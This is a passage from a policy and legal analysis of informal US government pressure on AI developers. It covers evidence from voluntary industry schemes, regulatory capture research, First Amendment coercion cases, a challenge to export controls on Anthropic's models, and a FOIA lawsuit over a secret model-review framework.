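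Both parts of this test require a comparison with what would have happened without state influence. CAISI's discovery of flaws in ChatGPT Agent comes closest to passing, since OpenAI had missed the flaws and fixed them within a day, though its own engineers might have found them a week later. The filter that Anthropic trained after the June export controls passes only if the method it blocks was dangerous. OpenAI has not named the changes it made to GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot apply the test to them. The people who know more have reasons to slant their accounts. A company may credit officials to stay on good terms with them, or insist that it had already planned the change.

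Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, attempted a comparison of this kind for the British scheme of that name. In 2011 the government invited companies in England to make voluntary pledges on alcohol, food, exercise and health at work. The health secretary promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", which is close to the test above. The researchers checked companies' reports of what they had done for signs that the work began before they joined. They judged that the deal might have prompted 26% of the actions on food, 15% on exercise, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. One business participant told them that 99% of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

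These figures are estimates, because the researchers had no baseline from before the deal and no comparison group. They did have the companies' written plans and annual progress reports, but a company that delays a model after a phone call from the White House files no such documents.

### The case for informal influence

Informal influence is fast. An American agency usually needs months or years to make a rule, while a company can restrict a model within hours of a call from an official. A statute allowing temporary restrictions, like the one Conner proposes, could let the government act just as fast, but Congress has not passed one.

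Officials also know things they cannot publish. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign military is using a particular model, a private warning lets the developer act without exposing the source. But the developer usually can't check a secret claim, so it can't easily tell whether the official is mistaken. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did not even describe the weakness at issue. Showing the evidence to employees with security clearances would help.

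A third argument is that nobody can write a good rule before there are good tests. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) accepts this for some dangers but not for hacking, where a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. Whether a model could help build a biological weapon is much more contested. Somebody still has to decide how much hacking ability is too much, but the argument for relying on officials' judgement is weaker for hacking than for biology. The American government's review of new models covers hacking but remains voluntary, even though a binding rule would be easiest to write in that area.

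The most practical argument for informal influence is that there is no federal statute to wait for, so the alternative to an informal request is often no request at all. This argument is hard to rebut in the short term but weaker over several years, because voluntary schemes can reduce the demand for legislation. Some companies joined the Responsibility Deal partly to stave off regulation, although Knai and colleagues found that they cared more about their reputations.

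### The case against it

Uneven treatment is unfair to companies and can defeat the purpose of a request. If officials hold back one developer's model and leave an equally capable competitor alone, customers can switch to the competitor and the danger remains. Defenders reply that some models are riskier than others, and that a targeted request spares companies whose models are harmless. That is a good reply if officials measure every model the same way, but outsiders currently cannot check whether they do.

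The officials who make the requests also tend not to be engineers. The commerce secretary and the national cyber director depend on CAISI's small staff or on the company itself for technical advice. Relying on the company is sometimes reasonable. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that industry can give regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack. A new statute would not supply the government with engineers, either. But publishing a draft rule lets an agency hear from outside experts before the rule takes effect, whereas an official on a private call hears mainly from a company with a commercial interest.

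Informal pressure can remove safeguards as easily as add them. The Pentagon used contracts and threats to demand that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use, while officials elsewhere used similar leverage to get more safety testing. The Pentagon would say it was also acting for safety, since a model that refuses an order in combat can get soldiers killed. Formal rules can also remove safeguards, as the clause the General Services Administration proposed for AI contracts would. But the agency had to publish that clause, so opponents could object before it took effect.

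The hardest objection to answer is that informal influence may discourage developers from being candid with officials. Suppose a developer finds a weakness in its model and can fix it quietly. If it tells officials, it expects a 10% chance that they will suspend the product, at a cost of $50 million, so reporting has an expected cost of $5 million. If it keeps quiet, there may be a 5% chance that somebody else exposes the weakness. Exposure would have to cost the company more than $100 million for reporting to be cheaper.

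After what happened to Fable 5, the next team that finds a way around a model's safeguards may hesitate to tell the US government. Officials could promise to treat companies that come forward leniently, but an unwritten promise offers little protection once the official who made it leaves. Anthropic now has to report malicious activity to the same department that can reimpose the export controls.

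### What chemical companies' promises achieved

Other industries have longer records than AI, and the chemical industry's is one of the best measured. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed all American chemical companies. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, with ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Members had to work towards cutting pollution, but each chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

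King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. Since 1987 American law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports, up to 1996, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. A company's score measured how clean it was for a company of its kind, and changes in the score showed whether it was improving relative to its competitors.

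Members improved no faster than other companies, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower progress disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look like everybody else.

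Over the same period, toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at that total would probably have called Responsible Care a success. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI, where companies may improve their safeguards because customers want them to or because the technology gets better, and officials can take the credit.

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get certified by an outside body. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification reduced emissions from members' plants compared with other chemical plants. But members' plants still polluted more, and the difference between the two groups' rates of improvement did not change measurably.

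The evidence on a government-run scheme, the 33/50 programme, is more favourable but disputed. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It promised not to punish companies for refusing or for missing the targets, and more than a thousand joined. By the EPA's own count, participants cut their releases by 51% and other companies by 38%, so most of the participants' reduction might have happened without the programme.

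*Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) followed about 20,000 facilities and compared changes at participating companies with changes elsewhere. It estimated that taking part cut toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by up to 66% while the programme ran, and by a further 20% to 30% after it ended. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 2,034 facilities and found no effect.

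The two studies used different comparison groups. All the facilities in Vidovic and Khanna's sample belonged to 197 companies that had joined the programme, and they compared plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. The parent company got the good publicity either way, so this tested whether a promise works when a plant gains nothing by making it. But if joining led a company to clean up all its plants, this comparison would miss the improvement. Hoang and colleagues could detect such an improvement, but they might overstate the programme's effect, because companies that were already becoming cleaner may have been keener to join. They also found cuts in chemicals that the programme did not cover, and these cuts grew after it ended. They interpret this as a lasting change in how companies worked, but the same pattern would be expected if participants were already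 following a different trend before they joined.

Researchers can debate this only because a law required every factory to report its emissions, including factories that had made no promises. Vidovic and Khanna note that companies' voluntary reports of their greenhouse gas reductions were found to be biased. No comparable public data covers AI companies' dangerous incidents or the strength of their safeguards, so an equivalent study would be impossible.

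### Why peer pressure worked better in nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams to inspect every plant and holds them to standards above the legal minimum. It has no legal power over its members, so it relies largely on embarrassment. Its head reads out each plant's grade at a private meeting of all the utilities' chief executives.

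King and Lenox contrast INPO with Responsible Care, citing research that considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They suggest that this was partly because INPO involved fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them. The most important reason they give is that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could punish a utility that ignored its peers. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

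It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO, since utilities were also responding to their regulator, the NRC, and to the memory of Three Mile Island. INPO has also had failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argued that a plant must fall below INPO's higher standards before it falls below the NRC's, so INPO should have caught the decline first.

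INPO keeps its reports secret, and the public has missed safety information as a result. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), GAO, Congress's audit office, found that over two years the NRC had decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued roughly 180 notices in that time, so the public missed about one in sixteen. One of the missing notices concerned relief valves that had been set wrongly at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO has already warned the industry.

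INPO told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less open with INPO's inspectors. The nuclear industry had a fairly good answer to this candour problem. Utilities had to report serious events to the NRC, which made those reports public. INPO's franker assessments stayed private, but the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read them and check that the utility had reported every significant safety problem. This let utilities speak openly to their peers without letting them hide accidents. AI developers that confide in officials have no such protection, and the public has no comparable federal record of serious AI incidents.

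The nuclear arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, but one thought it too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC's chairman praised INPO as far more intrusive than his own agency, and has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. But peer pressure has worked partly because of the regulator's oversight, so reducing that oversight would weaken it.

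### When voluntary schemes work

British food companies cut salt under a voluntary scheme in which, unlike in the Responsibility Deal, the government wrote the targets. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency set limits for 85 types of food after consulting the industry. It tracked the salt in products and tested people's urine to measure how much they were eating. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011. There was no comparison group either, but reductions this large are hard to attribute to habit. By contrast, industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the Responsibility Deal's main committee, and companies mostly chose pledges to inform and educate customers.

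| Scheme | Who set the targets | Who measured progress | Pressure from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Each company | The companies, though emissions data were public | Public opinion | No faster than non-members |
| 33/50 | EPA | Public emissions data | Publicity, but no penalties | Disputed |
| Responsibility Deal | Mostly industry | The companies | A faint threat of regulation | Little added |
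| British salt targets | Government | Government | Government tracking of products | Large cuts, no comparison group |
| INPO | INPO, above the legal minimum | INPO's inspectors | A regulator able to close plants | Safer plants, INPO's share unclear |

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied Responsible Care, later described in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* what effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have someone impartial check compliance, and have a way to revise their rules. The salt targets suggest that programmes should also have a numerical target that the companies did not choose themselves.

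By these conditions, the AI companies' general safety commitments look much like early Responsible Care, because each company set its own thresholds and nobody had the job of checking them. Government testing looks more promising. The testers are independent of the developer, they look for specific weaknesses, and after June 2026 no American company can doubt that the government can take a model offline. In that respect, the Commerce Department now backs CAISI much as the NRC backs INPO. But the NRC has published rules and its own inspectors at every plant, and utilities know what would lead it to act. AI developers also compete much harder than utilities did, so each loses more by being more careful than the others. Even so, government testing is the form of informal influence most likely to have made AI safer.

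### When companies influence the state

Officials and companies can both make requests through private channels, as David Sacks's phone call about the executive order showed. When the commerce secretary discussed GPT-5.6 with Sam Altman, either could ask something of the other. If a company argues for a weaker test on such a call, no critic is there to contradict it, and an official who raised a safety concern can be talked out of it.

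Researchers call the worst outcome regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms AI companies use to do this, grouped into five categories. One category, direct influence on policy, includes lobbying and political donations. Another, conflicting involvement, includes officials who take industry jobs or own shares in companies they regulate. The list also includes private meetings outside regulated lobbying channels.

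The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and covered periods around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 were articles the researchers had been sharing among themselves. Two people read each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. Before that, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so the categories evidently leave a lot of room for interpretation.

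The results also depended on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. Articles shared out of concern about corporate power will naturally describe more of it, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary coverage. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture takes place.

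Their idea of capture is also broad, and includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking existing laws, which may be bad behaviour without changing any policy. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which industry influence has to produce a policy that harms the public. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, whereas the classic theory of capture predicts strict rules that keep out competitors. The interviews predate the events of 2025 and 2026, so the experts might answer differently now.

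Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about the industry's influence is not public. This is a bigger problem for news coverage, because reporters learn of a private meeting when someone who attended wants them to, and that person also decides which side appears to have made the request. The average number of influence mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have been pushing harder by then, or people may have been talking to reporters more. If a company talked an official out of a safety test and both kept quiet, the data would not include it.

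## How courts treat informal government pressure

Someone harmed by an official's private request to a company can sometimes sue the official, usually under the First Amendment. The amendment bars the American government from suppressing speech but leaves private companies free to remove or refuse what they like. An official may therefore try to persuade a company to drop somebody's speech, but may not coerce the company into doing so. The Supreme Court drew this line in 1963 and confirmed it in 2024. The test fits AI companies awkwardly, partly because much of what officials ask of them has no obvious connection to speech.

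### Where persuasion ends

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island morality commission that had no power to punish anyone. It sent a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, lists of titles it considered unfit for people under 18. The letters thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer later visited to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped supplying the books. The state argued that the letters were only advice, which the firm could have ignored. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

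The publishers sued because the wholesaler had not. The Court thought a wholesaler who gives up a few titles loses too little to bother suing, while a publisher has much more at stake.

Maria Vullo, the defendant in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), had the power to punish because she ran New York's financial regulator. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that they were violating insurance law, and that she would be less interested in pursuing the violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was coercion, even though the violations were real and she had offered leniency instead of threatening a fine. The Court's definition, which a16z quotes, covers any conduct that a reasonable person would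 take, in context, as a threat to use government power to punish or silence the plaintiff's speech.

Lower courts were already weighing four factors in cases about informal government pressure, with no single factor decisive, and the Supreme Court accepted them as a useful guide. The factors are the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

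In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court used these factors to rule for Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had written to Amazon criticising it for promoting a book that she said spread falsehoods about Covid-19. Her language was strong, but one senator cannot penalise Amazon, and nothing suggested that Amazon had felt threatened.

Despite its victory, the NRA got no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 the appeals court ruled that she was immune because the law in 2018 had not clearly forbidden what the NRA accused her of. Federal officials are even harder to sue for damages. The statute the NRA used applies to people acting under state law, and the Supreme Court now almost never allows damages claims against federal officials when no statute provides for them. In practice, a person harmed by federal pressure can only ask a judge to order the officials to stop.

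### Why the pandemic case failed

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which began as *Missouri v. Biden*, two states and five social media users sought a court order to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about the pandemic. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

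The plaintiffs' main problem was proving that government pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts. Each had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before the platform removed that person's posts on it. But the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, and some had begun doing so before the officials contacted them. The plaintiffs also had to show that they would probably be harmed again, because they wanted an order covering future conduct. By the time most of the users joined the case, officials were contacting the platforms much less often.

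Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought one of the users, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to sue. He warned that officials would learn from the ruling that they could get away with pressure if they applied it subtly.

### Officials who announced their own requests

In the next round of cases, officials applied pressure openly. In October 2025 Apple removed several apps that people used to report sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) of the app's creator, Joshua Aaron. She had earlier said on Fox News that Aaron "better watch out", according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had threatened to prosecute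 CNN for reporting on the app.

Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of immigration operations, and Facebook shut down a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Kreisau Group, which made the app, and Kassandra Rosado, who ran the Facebook group, sued Bondi and Noem. Their *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) relied on the statement in *Vullo* that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

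In April 2026 Jorge Alonso, a federal judge in Chicago, found that Rosado and Kreisau would probably win. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools* reports that he decided to bar the administration from coercing the two companies into removing the app and the group. His finding is preliminary, but it suggests that *Murthy* does not stop plaintiffs who can quote an official taking credit for the removal.

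Aaron filed his own case in Washington in December 2025, and the court assigned it to Judge Dabney Friedrich, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. The government has asked her to dismiss it, arguing that Apple said it removed ICEBlock for breaching the App Store's guidelines, and that Aaron has not shown that pressure made the difference. The argument comes from *Murthy*. It is awkward for the government because its own attorney general boasted of the removal, but an app removed after a demand could have been removed without one. Friedrich does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

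### Who could have sued over GPT-5.6?

OpenAI itself is the obvious candidate to challenge the request that limited GPT-5.6 to about twenty partners in June 2026. It lost 13 days of full sales, so it could easily have shown an injury. Proving coercion would have been harder:

| Factor | Vullo and Lloyd's, as alleged | Bondi and ICEBlock | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | An offer of leniency | "Demanding" removal | A request, never published |
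| Power over the company | Direct regulator | Federal prosecution | Little for the two White House offices, export controls for Lutnick |
| Did the company feel threatened? | Lloyd's agreed to the terms | Apple cited its own guidelines | OpenAI has not said so |
| Consequences mentioned | Enforcement | Prosecution, though of others | None known, but two weeks after the letter to Anthropic |

The timing would have been OpenAI's best argument, since courts judge a request in context and every AI executive knew what had happened to Fable 5. But OpenAI would also have had to show that the officials meant to suppress speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and OpenAI was selling access to a model's answers, not publishing its weights. The government would have replied that it wanted to keep a hacking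 tool from criminals and did not care what opinions the model expressed. That reply is strong enough that a First Amendment claim would probably have failed.

A company with no speech claim can turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge decisions by federal agencies that are unlawful or unreasoned, but the act generally covers only "final agency action". Since *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), that has meant an action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A phone call asking a company to wait usually has no legal consequences, because the company may legally refuse. If OpenAI had sued, the government could have cited the White House official's statement that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI could have answered with Altman's memo about officials approving customers one by one.

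The act also applies only to agencies, which do not include the president or staff who merely advise him. The government could have argued that this description fits the two White House offices behind the request. (The argument might have failed for the science office, since an appeals court treated one of its predecessors as an agency in 1971.)

The same difficulty arose earlier, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the plan. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked worsening an already poor relationship. An official's lack of authority often makes a request harder to challenge in court, because there is no legal act for a judge to set aside.

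A customer that wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June could also have sued. Under *Murthy*, people who sue over lost access to someone else's speech must have a specific connection to the speaker. A paying customer, unlike an ordinary member of the public, would probably have one. The customer would also have had better evidence than the *Murthy* plaintiffs that the government caused the loss, because Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government's request.

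But OpenAI had also given its own reason for a phased release. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that the list of approved organisations is not public, so a company left off it could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it. Even a sympathetic judge could only have ordered the officials to withdraw their request, and OpenAI would still have been free to delay the company's access.

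If a plaintiff had got past these obstacles, officials would have told the judge that the model was dangerous, perhaps in a classified statement that only the judge could read. Courts generally defer to such predictions, as the D.C. Circuit did when it let the Pentagon exclude Claude. OpenAI could at least have countered with its own tests of the model's hacking ability, but an outside customer would have had almost no evidence to offer.

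Nobody is known to have sued over the pressure. OpenAI had the strongest evidence, but it also had the most to lose from a bad relationship with the government and was trying to get its model released within weeks. a16z argues that smaller companies can rarely spare the money or staff time for a lawsuit, even with good evidence. Bills before Congress would make such cases easier to bring.

### Legion LegalTech's challenge to the export letter

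The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was easier to challenge in court because it was a signed order with penalties attached. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the letter. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company, which had been building Fable 5 into its products, told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension.

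Legion was well placed to prove that the government caused its loss of access. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint as saying that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had simply obeyed the government under threat of enforcement. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, and the letter covered them directly. A company with only American staff would have found causation harder to prove, because the letter restricted foreigners. Anthropic cut off Americans because it could not tell them from foreigners, and the government could have blamed Anthropic for that decision.

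Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 export control law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

#### Had the department exceeded its powers?

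Legion's strongest claim was that using a model over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the question in detail. The rules treat "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's users never see its weights or code.

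The department's best response would have been that access can reveal the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, which would have been awkward for Legion. But the rules already cover a similar case. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code that programmers write from object code, the translated version that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. It is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model an export if the risk of reconstruction does not make sharing object code one.

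Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the department's authority at least plausible. He suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if, for example, they contained the information needed for a cyberattack. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

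Legion's argument from the emergency powers law was weaker. That law forbids the government to restrict "informational materials", which Legion argued included Fable 5 and its answers. But Lutnick had relied on the export law, which has no such limit, so the argument would have mattered mostly if the government had turned to emergency powers to defend the letter.

#### The limits on review

Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. This was a serious problem for Legion, even though it had a signed letter. A challenger can still argue that officials acted ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers, but must show a plain violation of a clear legal limit. Showing that the department probably misread the law is not enough.

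A Chinese manufacturer could not meet that standard in a case the D.C. Circuit decided in 2022, which Midpage summarises in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*. The department had put the company on an export blacklist over forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the law did not permit listings on human rights grounds and that the department had not given the specific facts its own rules required. The court thought the company was unlikely to succeed on either point. The decision would have bound the judge in Legion's case. *Out of Control*, a law journal article about another export rule, says American courts are a more viable place for a challenge than any alternative, but still calls such cases "relative long shots" because national security arguments are so powerful.

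Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, thinks the department is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and Moloney worries that judges will now redefine broad terms on which export controls depend, such as "national security". A judge who interpreted the law without deferring to the department might well have agreed with Legion about exports. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger would first have to persuade a judge that the decision matters for export control law, which is exempt from most of that act. The decision also doesn't require judges to second-guess officials on facts, such as how likely a foreign spy was to misuse Fable 5.

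#### How the case ended

No judge ruled on any of this. The government had not responded when The Next Web reported on the suit the day after Legion filed it, and no later answer appears to be public. Federal rules normally give the government 60 days to answer a complaint, but Lutnick withdrew the controls after seven days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin returning on 1 July.

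Legion then dropped the case. One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Legion might have been able to continue the case. Courts do not usually let a defendant end a case by stopping conduct that it could easily resume, and Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. But Legion had its model again and would have been paying lawyers to establish a principle. Much like the Rhode Island wholesaler, it now had too little at stake to justify a legal fight.

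### The "chokepoint" argument

In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published by Just Security, the law professor J. Benton Heath argues that avoiding courts is part of how the Trump administration prefers to govern. He borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, meaning a place in a network that others cannot avoid, such as a payment system. According to Heath, the administration increasingly organises itself around controlling chokepoints, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without ordinary rulemaking.

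The executive order of June 2026 could make access to the newest AI models another chokepoint. The order sets no time limit on the stage when only trusted partners have a model, so Heath thinks officials and a developer could in principle keep that model from the public indefinitely. The order also has agencies design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group.

Heath expects courts to quickly block a compulsory permit system with no statute behind it. Courts would have much less to block in a voluntary system, and the leading developers have a reason to accept one because it could help them keep out smaller competitors. A company may decline to sue because it fears officials or because it is getting something valuable from them, and the coercion cases mostly ignore the second motive.

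Heath wrote about the order's text shortly before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and acknowledged that the order might have no effect. The letter supports his point about broad discretion. It fits less well with the idea of an alliance between the White House and the leading developers, since one of them lost its two best models. The letter also relied on a statute, which gave Legion something to challenge.

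The main reply to Heath is that courts did act when someone sued. Judge Lin blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic, although the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's own exclusion in place. Judge Alonso ruled for Rosado and Kreisau. But Trump, Hegseth and Bondi all made their demands or threats in public. Judges have had far less opportunity to rule on requests that officials kept private.

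Anthropic sued twice over the Pentagon's blacklisting in March, but it did not sue over the export letter in June. When reporters asked about Legion's case, the company referred them to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Negotiating was probably the sensible choice. Anthropic's March lawsuit had produced an injunction in 17 days, which is fast for a federal court, and in that case it had officials' hostile posts as evidence. The export controls lasted 18 days and the delay to GPT-5.6 lasted 13, so an equally fast injunction would have restored Anthropic's models only one day sooner and would have come too late to help OpenAI.

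## What records of informal influence exist

A court can rule on a private request from officials only if someone can show that they made it, and outsiders seldom have a document showing this. The best-documented attempt to get such records is *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a lawsuit over the unpublished framework under which American officials review new AI models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions.

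### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the Treasury. The group asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The request covered messages on phone apps and notes of phone calls as well as formal documents.

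Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a FOIA request. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) told the group it would need longer because of "limited resources". Commerce and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request, and the science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route. ONCD is small, though its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions a full-time contract lawyer who specialises in FOIA.

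Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, arguing that officials applied the secret rules again with every new model, so the records would be out of date within weeks. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold a model must reach. The following week, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked President Trump to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

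The science office responded first, with 132 pages that it had almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer.

On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms officials had given AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get models early, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, the cyber director's office answered for all four defendants. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all in full.

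The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The refusal did not necessarily breach that agreement, because an agency that agrees to produce documents can normally still claim exemptions.

The answer took 84 days, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government-wide backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. Suing probably helped speed up the answer. Groups on both sides of politics commonly sue for records, and America First Legal, a conservative group, had sued the same cyber office under FOIA in February.

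### The Vaughn index

With its refusal, the office sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each record an agency is withholding and the exemption it claims. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which an appeals court complained that a requester cannot argue about documents he knows nothing about. Agencies generally have to supply an index only once somebody has sued. Protect Democracy posted this one on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the entries:

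| Withheld record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

**Exemption 1** protects information that the government has properly classified for reasons of national defence or foreign policy. The office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That resembles the test for Top Secret information, which is surprising because officials had gone through the framework with staff from more than ten companies in August.

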